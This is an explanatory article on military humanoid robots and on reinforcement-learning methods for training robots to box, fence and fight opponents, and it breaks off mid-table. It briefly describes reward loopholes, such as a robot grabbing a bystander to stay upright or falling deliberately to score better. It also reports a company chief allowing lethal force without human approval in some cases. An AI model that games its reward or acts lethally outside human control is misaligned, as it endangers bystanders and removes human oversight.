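# Combat robots that learn to fight human-shaped opponents, and the risk of their failure in battle

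## Fighting robots today and the terms needed to discuss them

A combat robot is a machine that takes part in fighting, whether it carries a weapon, lays explosives or scouts ahead of soldiers. Most follow a person's remote commands or rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have also trained robots and simulated bodies to box, fence and manoeuvre against an opponent, learning their moves through practice. Learned skills are harder to interpret and test than programmed ones, which matters when a machine can hurt people. The effect of this change also depends on how capable the machines are, and judging by the public evidence in late 2026, they fall well short of their publicity.

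### Learning to stay upright

A programmer could write rules by hand to keep a two-legged robot on its feet when somebody pushes it. For example, one rule could make the robot step forward if its trunk tilts forward past a certain angle. But the list of rules soon becomes very long, because pushes can come from any direction and at any point of the stride.

The learning approach replaces the list with a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many times a second, the policy takes in numbers such as the joint angles and the tilt of the trunk and outputs a command for each motor. The function is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so at first the robot falls over immediately.

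To improve them, the designer needs a way to score each attempt. That score is the reward, a number that a formula produces at every moment of the attempt. A simple formula for this robot would give 1 point for each time step in which the hips stay above 70 centimetres, minus a small charge for motor effort, and nothing after a fall. The total for one attempt is then

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. Reinforcement learning means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much of this total as possible. The robot makes an attempt, the training program compares the result with what the policy usually earns, and it shifts the parameters so that the actions behind a better result become more likely. After enough attempts the robot steps, crouches or throws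 out an arm when somebody pushes it.

The designer wrote only the formula, not those moves, and the learner receives no other statement of the goal. If the formula has no term for bystanders, it does not penalize the robot for grabbing one to stay upright.

Thousands of falls would wreck a real robot, so most of the practice takes place in simulation, where a program computes how a modelled body moves under gravity, contact and motor force. Engineers run many copies at once, faster than real time, then load the trained policy onto the physical machine. The difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on hardware is called the sim-to-real gap. The simulated floor may grip better than wet grass, and a real motor responds a few milliseconds late and weakens as the battery drains. A policy that wasn't trained under such conditions can fall at the first shove outdoors, even if it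 recovered from ten thousand shoves in simulation.

Fighting makes the problem harder in a particular way. Random pushes do not search for the robot's weak side, and an opponent does.

### What counts as a human-shaped opponent

The phrase "human-shaped opponent" covers a simulated human body, a humanoid robot and a live person, and evidence about one applies poorly to the others.

A simulated body is a jointed figure with human proportions inside a physics program. A learner can knock it down millions of times without harming anyone, so simulation is the best place to study the strategies that training produces. Success in simulation does not show that a physical robot could land the same blow.

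When the opponent is a humanoid robot, the blows have real mass behind them, and the bout tests the motors and joints as well as the policy. Researchers have begun to train humanoids to box, and robots boxed in front of spectators at the World Humanoid Robot Games in China in August 2026. This evidence is limited because the ring is flat, there are rules, and the other robot is about as clumsy as the learner.

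A live person has intentions and can change tactics after a single exchange. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), told the BBC that soldiers have easily foiled AI systems by behaving oddly, such as by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads (article reposted by Hiru News in June 2026). AI-flown fighter aircraft have met human pilots in test flights, but there the machine faces a piloted aircraft rather than a human body. People are also the only opponents on whom a robot cannot practise freely, because the practice would injure them. Evidence is therefore likely to stay thinnest for fights against live people, the opponents a robot would face in war.

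### China

Two days after the Games ended, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) called on researchers to speed the transfer of such technology from laboratories to military training grounds. Reuters reported this in an investigation that The Indian Express carried in September 2026, the best public account of the Chinese military's work with humanoids. Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records and found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational PLA unit.

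Reuters did find a good deal of preparation. The PLA issued a tender for a humanoid robot in May 2025 and another four months later for a system for "intelligent perception and dexterous operation". Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled either tender. In June 2026 the PLA set aside roughly $300,000 for a system to collect recordings from cameras, radar and motion sensors and label them for use with humanoids. The sum is small, but the purchase suggests an interest in robots that learn, since labelled data of this sort is used to train a learned policy and is of little use to a robot that only follows an operator. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had meanwhile modelled an assault in which six robots help ground troops clear a building, using equipment they expected to be available in five to ten years. Their paper did not specify the robots'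 weapons, their rules of engagement or how they would handle civilians.

Records of this kind are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has, because an armed prototype in a secret unit would probably not appear in a public tender. Still, the finding fits the opinion of the engineers Reuters consulted, and Reuters itself says the robots use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

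For the robots that China has shown, who or what controls them matters more than their armour. An army robot at an international cadets' event in November 2025 copied the movements of an operator in a motion-sensor suit almost instantly, according to La Razón's *China presenta su nuevo 'terminator'*. A robot like this can punch well without having learned anything about fighting, because the operator supplies the skill, though it may well use a learned policy to keep its balance. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, offers a full-size humanoid called Fuxi. Company materials from August 2026 claim that its uses include sentry duty, patrol and all-weather reconnaissance. Norinco also says that a remote operator can control Fuxi through its teleoperation system. Reuters notes that this would avoid having the robot make all its own decisions, which many roboticists consider the hardest problem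 with humanoids.

In early December 2026 Chinese state television broadcast footage of a life-size military humanoid in helmet and body armour, ahead of its public debut at the Zhuhai air show. The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* describes the robot crawling, placing a dummy demolition charge and waving forward a group of four-legged "robot wolves". CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата. Видео* (2026), which attributes the humanoid to Norinco, places the group's gun, an automatic firearm, on the back of one of the wolves. The humanoid's roles are engineer, scout and chemical-defence specialist.

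The broadcaster demonstrated remote control most clearly. A reporter put on a wearable control device, and the robot squatted, stood and walked as she did. Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* includes conflicting accounts of the robot's autonomy. A Norinco spokesman claims the robot can navigate and patrol autonomously, but Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, judged from the same video that it still needs a human to steer it around obstacles. Song's assessment deserves more weight because the spokesman was promoting a product, and a commentator in a state newspaper has little reason to understate the robot's abilities. It is unclear who or what controlled the robot while it crawled and laid the charge, or whether any Chinese unit has received one.

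The Chinese government treats the military potential of walking robots as real. CNews reports that exporters of some walking robots will need a licence from 29 December 2026 because, according to the commerce ministry, the robots could be used in reconnaissance and in work with explosives.

### The US Army's contest

The United States has tested the same idea publicly. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) announced an Army contest for prototype "militarized humanoids capable of working alongside Soldiers", with up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. The Army received 103 proposals and picked ten finalists. Nine demonstrated their work at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026.

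Four of the five winning companies won with components or software: a battery system, a compact power generator, fingertip sensors, and a program that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot. The only complete humanoid that Kent lists on the Army's behalf in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech* is "Alex", from IHMC Robotics. Kent says it is controlled by a hybrid of artificial intelligence and human direction.

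Military Times reports that Alex crossed a field on spoken commands, so a person chose where it went and the machine presumably managed its own footing. A human drove it by remote control through the woods and over gravel. It gripped a small shovel and began to dig, but failed to get the dirt into a bucket. It finally collapsed and was taken away on a gurney.

One collapse shows little about how often Alex falls. Griffin gave more general evidence when he told the same outlet that each of the Army's requirements was beyond the state of the art. He said no existing robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours. His team aimed to build a robot that could move around unsupported at a reasonable pace and respond to commands. None of the reported demonstrations involved fighting an opponent.

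### Foundation's Phantom in Ukraine

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, has the strongest claim to battlefield experience. In February 2026 it gave Ukraine two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids, initially to support reconnaissance at the front, according to a *Time* report relayed in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026). The company called this the first deployment of a humanoid robot in a combat theatre, according to Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*. It also said that the tests had proved the robot's potential to pick up supplies.

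The hardware makes any larger role hard to believe. The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw had no battery, no protection from dust or water, weak hands and no way of getting up after a fall. РБК-Украина's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* reports that the company learned from the trials that field robots need to right themselves and need stronger joints and more endurance. The article covers the successor model, which Foundation presented in November 2026. Foundation wants its robot to carry a rifle, but keeping it upright when pushed is still an engineering problem.

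Accounts differ on whether the Phantom is being tested with weapons in Ukraine. In the BBC article, Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, says that the company's pilot with the US military covers only weapons handling, while "weaponisation" is part of the testing in Ukraine. A month later he told Euronews that he expected to begin testing weapons options "as early as next year", meaning 2027. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* summarises that interview. РБК-Украина describes the Ukrainian trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, and says the firm does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. The two later accounts agree with each other, and none of the three describes a Phantom firing a weapon in Ukraine, so it is safest to assume that armed tests are still only planned.

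Even the evidence for the unarmed deployment comes largely from the company. *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), by the local San Francisco outlet Focal News, reports that federal records and experts dispute Foundation's claims about battlefield deployments and Pentagon contracts. The article is a weak source for a serious charge, but it is a reason to treat the claims with caution. Another reason is that the company has a target of at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, while РБК-Украина reports late wages for October 2026.

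A person can operate the Phantom remotely. EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?* describes teleoperation through a virtual-reality headset and reports that a visiting journalist made the robot punch, walk and fall. For autonomous operation, the robot uses an AI system called Cortex. Pathak says one model interprets a goal, such as mapping a building, and makes a plan, while a second predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's movements. It is unclear how much of the work in Ukraine the robots did by themselves. Pathak wants a human to approve lethal force, but he allows exceptions where firing without approval might avert a catastrophe.

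Cortex learns its tasks from demonstrations, and Foundation says the new version can learn a single operation from as few as 60. Copying a person who lifts a crate is different from training in thousands of bouts against an opponent who is trying to win, and none of the accounts of Phantom describes that second kind of training.

### Learning during combat

A robot could in principle also change its own parameters while it fights, which is called online learning. Public sources up to early December 2026 show no fielded ground robot that does this. Among the nearest candidates, Phantom improved after Ukraine because engineers redesigned it between models. Another candidate, which is not a humanoid, is the driving system that Scout AI (2025) demonstrated on an uncrewed ground vehicle at a US Army evaluation in Texas. Its software is learned end to end, from camera image to action. The company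 praises the system's adaptability in its press release, but a system can adapt to new terrain using only its earlier training, and the release does not mention learning in the field.

An army with a robot that learned in battle would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples does not prove that none exists. Without public examples, any claim about how such a robot behaves in war must for now be extrapolated from simulation, sport and tests.

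## Fixed programs, frozen policies and robots that keep learning

"A robot that learns" can be a machine that finished learning before it left the laboratory or one whose behaviour is still changing. In a fight, this difference affects whether an opponent who finds a weakness can use it again. The phrase covers three designs, and the older scripted robot is the baseline for comparing them.

### The four designs

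A scripted robot can react to its sensors, but a programmer wrote the procedure behind each reaction.

A frozen policy comes out of training with learning switched off. In symbols,

a = π_θ(o)

Here π is the policy, θ stands for all of its parameters together, o is the observation (the current sensor readings) and a is the action (the motor commands). Engineers fix θ before deployment, so the same observation leads to the same action every time. (Some policies add a little randomness, in which case the same observation leads to the same probabilities.)

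A frozen policy with memory has one more input:

a = π_θ(o, h)

The history h is a record of recent observations and actions, which may cover half a second or a whole bout. The parameters stay fixed here too, but the robot can respond differently to identical sensor readings if different events came before them.

A robot that keeps learning changes θ itself after deployment. The basic rule is

θ_new = θ + α∇J(θ)

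J(θ) is the total reward per attempt, averaged over many attempts. The gradient, ∇J(θ), contains one number for each parameter: the rate at which J would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The step size α is a small positive number. Suppose that one parameter is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2 and α is 0.01. The parameter's new value is 0.50 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.52. The program updates every parameter this way at once, gathers new experience and repeats. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the same rule before deployment, and here the program keeps applying it after deployment. Because the program estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, some steps make the policy worse.

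A robot can make these changes itself through online learning, or a central computer can pool the experience of many robots and send them all a new version. But *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), reports that most humanoid systems do not change after deployment.

### One feint against each design

Suppose a boxer feints at the robot's left side three times in a row. The fourth time, the boxer starts the same way but hits the robot's right side with the other fist.

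The scripted robot is programmed to raise its left guard when a fist approaches from the left. When the boxer feints left on the fourth exchange, the robot raises that guard and is hit on the right. It will respond to the same feint in the same way in later bouts unless a programmer rewrites the rule. The programmer could add a counter that makes the robot ignore the left fist after three feints, but a boxer could then feint three times and throw a real punch from the left.

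The frozen policy might do better from the start. If its training included many feints, it may have learned to recognize them from a small cue, such as hips that stay still, and the robot then keeps its guard in the middle on all four exchanges. If it didn't learn this, it guards left on all four. Either way, the robot learns nothing from the three feints, so a boxer who finds an opening can use it again in the next bout or the next week.

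By the fourth exchange, the policy with memory has a record of three punches that never landed. If it faced repeated feints in training, it may now keep its right side covered. But if it trained against repetitive opponents, it may treat three moves to the left as a sign of a fourth, and the feint would work better than it would against a robot without memory. If engineers clear the memory before the next bout, the boxer can repeat the trick from the beginning. Even if they don't, the feints will probably have dropped out of the record after a week, because these memories are often only seconds long.

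The robot that keeps learning may do nothing new on the fourth exchange, because it has not yet taken the blow that would reveal its mistake, and many systems only update between bouts. The update after the bout makes the mistaken guard a little less likely, but one blow is a small sample, so the next bout may look much the same. After a week against this boxer, the robot probably covers its right side, but it may have become worse at stopping real punches to the left if it met few of them that week. An enemy could cause this kind of bad habit on purpose. If the robot belongs to a fleet that shares updates, machines that never met the boxer also change.

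The closest experiment to this last case took place in simulation. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, a sumo-wrestling environment in which a wrestler met the same opponent for several rounds and both could change their parameters between rounds. Training set the wrestler's starting parameters and step sizes so that a few updates, based on little experience, would produce a good policy for the next round. With so little experience, these wrestlers adapted better than wrestlers that used other methods.

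The researchers also found that training was unstable and often diverged when each update began where the last one ended. They therefore computed every update from the same starting parameters, so a wrestler of this kind stays within a few steps of its original policy however many rounds it fights. This suggests that a week of accumulated learning is harder to get right than a single adjustment, at least with the methods of 2017.

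### Soccer robots against their script

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) measures a frozen policy against the scripted movements available for the Robotis OP3, a humanoid 51 centimetres tall that weighs 3.5 kilograms. The team at Google DeepMind trained the policy to play one-against-one soccer in simulation, then loaded it onto real robots without further training. Before the comparison, they tuned the scripts for walking and turning on a real robot.

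| Movement on the real robot | Scripted controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, kick from a standing start | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

With the learned policy, the robot walked nearly three times as fast as with the script, turned four times as fast and got up in little more than a third of the time, but its standing kick was no better. Much of the extra speed came from movements that a cautious programmer would avoid. The script keeps the robot's weight over its feet, while the learned policy makes it lean forward, push off from the edge of its foot and spin on one corner of the foot.

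Part of the gap, however, reflects a weak script. Haarnoja and colleagues also cite earlier work that optimised hand-designed controllers for a simulated OP3, using the type of controller that leading robot-soccer teams use. Those controllers walked at 0.45 metres per second and turned at 2.01 radians per second, which cuts the learned policy's lead to about 27% in walking and 42% in turning. The comparison is rough because the simulated motors were unrealistically powerful. People also designed key poses that were used to train the learned policy to get up.

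A frozen policy can still adjust its behavior to the situation. In each of ten simulated trials where the opponent stood motionless with the ball, the learner first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the learner went straight to the ball. The policy's parameters were the same in both cases, and it acted differently because its observations differed.

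The policy could not have counted feints, though, because its input included the opponent's current position and velocity but no record of what the opponent had done earlier. It did receive the last five readings from the robot's own body, which cover an eighth of a second, so whether a policy has memory is a matter of degree. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that a full history could help the robot adapt to its opponent in subtler ways.

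The results also come from a controlled setting, where fourteen cameras around the pitch gave the robots the positions of the ball and the opponent. When the robot had to stand up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. The policy was so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

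### Adapting to damage, load and terrain

Several recent results with real legged robots use a frozen policy with memory. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) established this approach with a four-legged robot that crossed sand, stairs and slippery ground. One network estimates the current conditions from the robot's recent movements, and another uses that estimate to control the legs. The team trained both networks entirely in simulation and did not adjust them further on the real robot.

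In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the memory from a fraction of a second to many seconds. They trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated bodies, then loaded it onto real robots it had not been trained on. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. They also cut off a robot's lower legs. At first it only stepped in place, but after seven or eight seconds it moved forward with large swings of its thighs.

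LocoFormer's memory can also carry over from one attempt to the next. In one test, LocoFormer controlled a two-legged robot with no ankle motors, which was so unstable that the policy had little time to adapt before a fall. It failed on the first attempt, but by the third it walked steadily and withstood pushes, with the same parameters throughout. A fighting robot with this ability could improve from one bout to the next without online learning, but the bouts would have to be close together, because the memory in a typical version reaches back about 18 seconds at most.

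*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design with a much shorter history. The four-legged robot takes about 0.4 seconds to estimate how far its joints can move and how much load it carries. The paper describes the resulting gait as stable, but in trials adaptation clearly helped the robot without making it dependable. With the joints of one leg restricted to 30% of their normal range, the robot succeeded in eight trials out of ten, compared with two without adaptation. With a 5-kilogram load, it succeeded in five out of ten, compared with none. With the leg restricted to 10%, it succeeded in only three.

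These results only partly apply to fighting. A load stays the same while the robot works out how heavy it is, but a boxer can change tactics as soon as the robot adjusts. A punch can also land in less than 0.4 seconds. None of these teams tested its robot against an opponent.

A robot can adapt without a learned policy. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) presents an algorithm for a six-legged robot that has lost one or two legs. The algorithm works out a new stepping order for the remaining legs, then searches for a better path for each one. The robot is still scripted by the definition above, even though no programmer chose its final gait.

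*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a method that falls between a frozen policy and continued learning. After damage, a simulated six-legged robot tries up to ten of its 24 stored gaits and keeps the best. Each trial lasts less than a second, or twice as long if the gait looks promising. The method resembles a frozen policy with memory because the gaits never change, but the robot also revises its predictions of how well each will work. It ended up with a very poor gait 28 percentage points less often than with a comparable method, but it still walked poorly after losing all or part of a leg.

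### Changing the parameters after deployment

Only a few of the recent projects update the policy's parameters from real-world experience. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a physical humanoid learns while a robot arm, which it would not have on a battlefield, protects and guides it. The humanoid improved a walking policy trained in simulation, and it learned a swinging movement from scratch within 15 minutes.

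Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, move the learning off the robot. They wanted a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms to carry a 15-kilogram load or walk on an oiled sheet. For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of the robot's real movement under 20 versions of the policy. They used the data to correct a neural network that predicts how the robot's body will move, retrained the policy inside that network and loaded it back onto the robot. The original policy had failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained one succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on oil.

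Dai and colleagues also compared retraining in simulation with a policy based on the memory method of Kumar and colleagues. With the heavy load, the retrained policy completed 97% of its walking segments and the memory policy 70%, though the memory policy's result varied widely between training runs. On slippery ground, they completed 99% and 95%. Retraining requires half an hour of data collection, which is a long time for a robot in a fight to spend on a gain of four percentage points.

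Retraining can also go wrong without the predictive network showing any sign of it. After the team corrected that network with data from only one policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in a full physics simulation. When the team extended the practice runs from 2 seconds to 20, small prediction errors accumulated, and success on slippery ground fell from 94% to 13%.

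Fleet updates are so far most advanced in robots that handle objects. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making tea. The robots sent records of their successes, failures and human corrections to a shared store. A central program used these records to improve a single policy and periodically sent the new version back to the fleet. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies a similar cycle to up to 96 robots, without additional expert demonstrations. An army with hundreds of identical machines could in principle do the same, but neither project involved walking or an opponent.

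### What an engineer can inspect

An engineer who reads the scripted robot's rule about the left fist can see the opening before the fight starts. Long programs are harder to read because their rules interact. If the script contains a search, as Farghdani and Chhabra's does, the engineer can read the procedure but must run it to find out which gait it produces.

A frozen policy contains no such rule to read. An engineer can print out every parameter but cannot tell from thousands of numbers when the robot will raise its guard. In practice, engineers sample the policy's behavior by feeding it observations and recording its actions. They cannot test every case, because even three positions for each of the soccer robot's 20 joints would make 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, postures, and the positions of the ball and the opponent vary too. The advantage of a frozen policy is that it stays the same,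 so engineers can replay a failure from its recorded inputs and earlier test results remain valid for the policy, although the robot's body may have worn since.

If a policy has memory, engineers have to test sequences of observations as well as single ones. If a boxer has three possible moves in each exchange, ten exchanges allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different histories. Some designs let engineers see part of what the system is computing. For tests on their real robot, Li and colleagues chose a version of their system that reports its estimates in physical terms, such as the extra mass on the trunk, so that people could inspect them during a trial. An engineer can then see whether the load estimate is wrong, but not why a given estimate leads to a given step.

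If the parameters change after deployment, the test report describes θ but the robot runs θ_new. Validating a policy and then freezing it avoids this mismatch. If the policy must change, engineers can save each version and repeat the tests. This is easiest with fleet updates, because the central computer holds the new version before any robot receives it. Online learning on the robot has no natural point at which to stop and test. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evaluation should follow the robot as it changes instead of certifying one version, but they found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep learning after deployment. They also found that existing systems have no explicit safeguard to stop an update from erasing a skill that safety depends on.

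## How a robot is trained against a human-shaped opponent

A robot can learn to keep its balance from random pushes, but a boxing robot needs an opponent that improves as it does. Researchers usually create one by training two policies against each other at the same time. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what another does.

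### A fight as a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. If u₁ and u₂ are the two fighters' rewards at any moment, then

u₁ = −u₂

Suppose an attacker punches at the head or the body, and a defender guards one of the two. An unguarded hit gives the attacker 1 point and takes 1 from the defender, and a blocked punch does the reverse. If the defender always guards the head, the attacker's best response is to punch the body every time. The defender's best response is then to guard the body, which makes the head the better target. Two learners that respond only to each other's latest habit can repeat this cycle for a long time.

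To avoid this, the designer can judge each policy by how it does against the opponent that suits it least. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, state the aim for each boxing robot in this form:

find the π₁ that maximizes [ the minimum over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) ]

J is again the average total reward, here for fighter 1. The minimum selects the opponent's policy π₂ that gives fighter 1 the lowest J, and the maximum selects the π₁ that makes this lowest J as high as possible. In the punching example, the attacker should choose the head or the body at random with equal probability, which averages 0 points whatever the defender does. An attacker who goes for the head 70% of the time averages −0.4 against a defender who always guards it.

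A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when neither fighter can gain by changing policy alone. If neither can gain more than a small amount ε, the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Nobody can calculate a Nash equilibrium exactly for two humanoids that choose new joint positions 50 times a second. Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, is one way to approximate it. Each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past play instead of to its latest habit. In the punching example, each response is still all head or all body, but over many rounds the averages settle towards half and half. Fictitious self-play applies this principle to learned policies.

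### From recorded boxers to a boxing policy

RoboStriker is a method for training the G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid about 1.3 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. The paper on it came out in January 2026, and a substantially revised version, *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), followed in August. Both versions start from the problem that most combinations of positions for the G1's 29 joints make it fall, so an untrained robot that tries random movements collapses before it can learn what reward a punch brings. The method therefore teaches the robot to move like a boxer before teaching it to fight.

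The team recorded professional boxers with motion capture and added a mirror image of every recording, which brought the total to about 30 minutes of strikes, defence and footwork. After fitting these movements to the G1's proportions, they used reinforcement learning to train a controller that copies them. The reward depends on how closely the robot matches the boxer's pose and speed. The robot has no opponent at this stage.

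The next stage turns the copied movements into a space of possible moves. One network, the encoder, represents what the robot is about to do as a code of 32 numbers. Another, the decoder, uses the code and the robot's current posture to produce targets for the 29 joints. Random joint targets usually topple the robot, but a random code should produce something close to a movement that a boxer made. This makes the code useful even though it has more numbers than the robot has joints.

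To stop later training from pushing the code to extreme values, the program rescales it to a length of 1:

z → z / ‖z‖

If the code had two numbers instead of 32, the code (3, 4) would be divided by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). The size of the code also matters. With only 8 numbers, the robot's body points were on average 128 millimetres from where they should have been, and the fighter won 7% of its bouts against the 32-number version. With 64 numbers, the copying was slightly more accurate than with 32, but the fighter won only 39% of its bouts against the 32-number version. Yin and colleagues attribute this lower win rate to the larger space the fighter had to search.

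Next, the robot practises on an opponent that stands still. A new policy chooses the codes based on where each fighter's fists are relative to the other's torso. The policy earns reward for facing the opponent, closing in and landing hits. It also earns a style reward. A separate network learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded boxers', and the policy scores higher when the robot's movements pass for theirs.

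The last stage of training is a version of fictitious self-play. Each fighter has two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to find the best response to the opponent. The second, the average network, learns to imitate what the first has done over all of training, so it represents the fighter's average past behaviour. It learns from a store of one million samples, which the program refreshes so that early and late behaviour are equally likely to be in it. During practice, each fighter switches at random between its two networks, so its opponent has to respond to old behaviour as well as new. The August paper's formula has the average network act 10% of the time, but its step-by-step procedure has it act 90% of the time. The team keeps the average network at the end.

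All of this ran on a single graphics card, which simulated 4,096 bouts side by side.

### How well RoboStriker fights

Yin and colleagues tested the finished policy in simulation against versions they had trained differently. Each figure is an average over about 82,000 bouts.

| How the opponent learned | RoboStriker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play against randomly chosen past versions | 68.5% |
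| Simple self-play, against the latest version only | 76.2% |
| Full method without the style reward | 82.4% |
| Practice against one fixed opponent | 84.5% |
| Practice on a standing target only | 95.4% |
| Self-play without the standing target first | 98.5% |
| Self-play directly over 29 joints, with the style reward | 92.5% |
| Self-play directly over 29 joints | 100.0% |

The preparation before self-play mattered more than the kind of self-play. A fighter that learned to control its 29 joints directly lost every bout. Adding the style reward helped a little, but the fighter still lost more than nine bouts in ten, so the decoder accounts for most of the advantage. Preparation alone was not enough, since the policy trained only to hit a standing target rarely beat one that had trained against a moving opponent.

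These win rates don't measure punching alone. A bout ends when any part of a robot except its feet touches the ground, so a fighter can win because its opponent lost its balance unaided. Yin and colleagues also measured how many punches landed against the simple self-play policy, and found 69% for RoboStriker and 14% for the fighter trained directly over the joints. But they counted a punch as landed if its force exceeded 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A punch that light would not hurt a person, so this measure tests accuracy rather than power. All the opponents also came from the same team and had the same simulated body.

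In the hardware test, two real G1s fought each other in a room with motion capture, and no human took part as an opponent. An external system tracked markers on each robot's pelvis 100 times a second and supplied their relative positions, so neither robot had to find its opponent with its own sensors. Yin and colleagues report that the robots stayed stable while exchanging blows, but they give no win rate or count of falls for the real robots.

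### Boxing without recorded boxers

A robot can also learn to punch without recordings of boxers. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated G1 on the rules of a boxing game. The robot's policy has two levels. The upper level observes the opponent and picks one of six skills about three times a second. The lower level carries out the skill and senses only the robot's own body. The six skills have no set meaning at first. A separate network predicts from the robot's movements which skill is active, and the lower level earns extra reward when the prediction is right, so the skills become distinct. The reward for winning makes them useful in the game.

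The opponents come from a pool of the robot's earlier versions. If the pool holds K versions, the program picks the newest with probability p and each older one with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). With ten versions and p = 0.6, the robot fights the newest version in 60% of bouts and each of the nine others in about 4%. The settings listed for the boxing game use a lower p of 0.3, so the robot fights older versions more often.

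By the end of training, the robot could walk, guard and punch, and it won more than 80% of its bouts against every earlier version in the test. It also combined skills in ways that nobody had specified. Switching from one skill to another made it lean back out of reach, and switching back made it throw its weight forward into a strong punch.

In this game, damage grows with the square of the glove's speed, and a hit to the head counts 1.5 times as much. A fall voids the round and carries a tenth of the penalty for a defeat, so in principle a robot that is about to lose would score better by falling over. Rho and colleagues do not report that any fighter did this, but the example shows how much the scoring affects what a robot learns.

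Both projects build on simulated fights from 2017 to 2021. Rho and colleagues trace the idea to *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), in which Trapit Bansal and colleagues used competition to teach simulated bodies to run, block, tackle and kick. The games included wrestling, and Bansal also worked on that year's RoboSumo experiments. In 2021, Jungdam Won, Deepak Gopinath and Jessica Hodgins trained simulated humanoids to box and fence. As in RoboStriker, the fighters learned movements from recordings before they learned tactics. Rho and colleagues adapted their boxing rewards from this work.

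People have played against one of the policies that Rho and colleagues trained, though not against the boxer. Four users each played five rounds of sumo against a simulated four-legged robot, and together they won two of the 20 rounds.

### A fencing robot against live people

The most informative test against people comes from *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (Yang, Habibi and colleagues, 2022), in which volunteers fenced with a PR2, a two-armed robot about the size of an adult. Each side held a bat, and a spherical target area lay between them. The human attacked and the robot defended. The human gained a point for every hundredth of a second that their bat spent in the target area untouched, and lost 10 points if the robot's bat hit it there. A game lasted 20 seconds, and neither player could move from the spot.

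The robot learned in simulation, where one PR2 attacked and another defended. At first each trained against the other's latest version, with extra reward to guide its movements. Then the extra reward stopped, and each trained against randomly chosen earlier versions. From six such runs, the team picked the three defenders whose movements differed most. They added the defender from the end of the first phase, for a total of four frozen policies.

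In the first study, 16 people played five games against each of four policies. Yang and colleagues had expected players to improve within five games, and had planned to interrupt this learning by switching policies. But average scores did not improve significantly against any policy. People who scored best tended to have more variable scores, which the team took as a sign that trying different strategies helps. The link is partly arithmetic, because more variable scores are more likely to include a high one. But the top five players also varied their movements more than the bottom five.

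In the second study, people had longer to learn, and a scripted opponent was added for comparison. The script kept the robot's bat between the target and the nearest point of the human's bat, with some random movement added. Ten people played ten games against the script and ten against one of the learned policies.

| | Scripted robot | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 383.5 | 349.1 |
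| Average human improvement per game | 30.0 points | 15.7 points |

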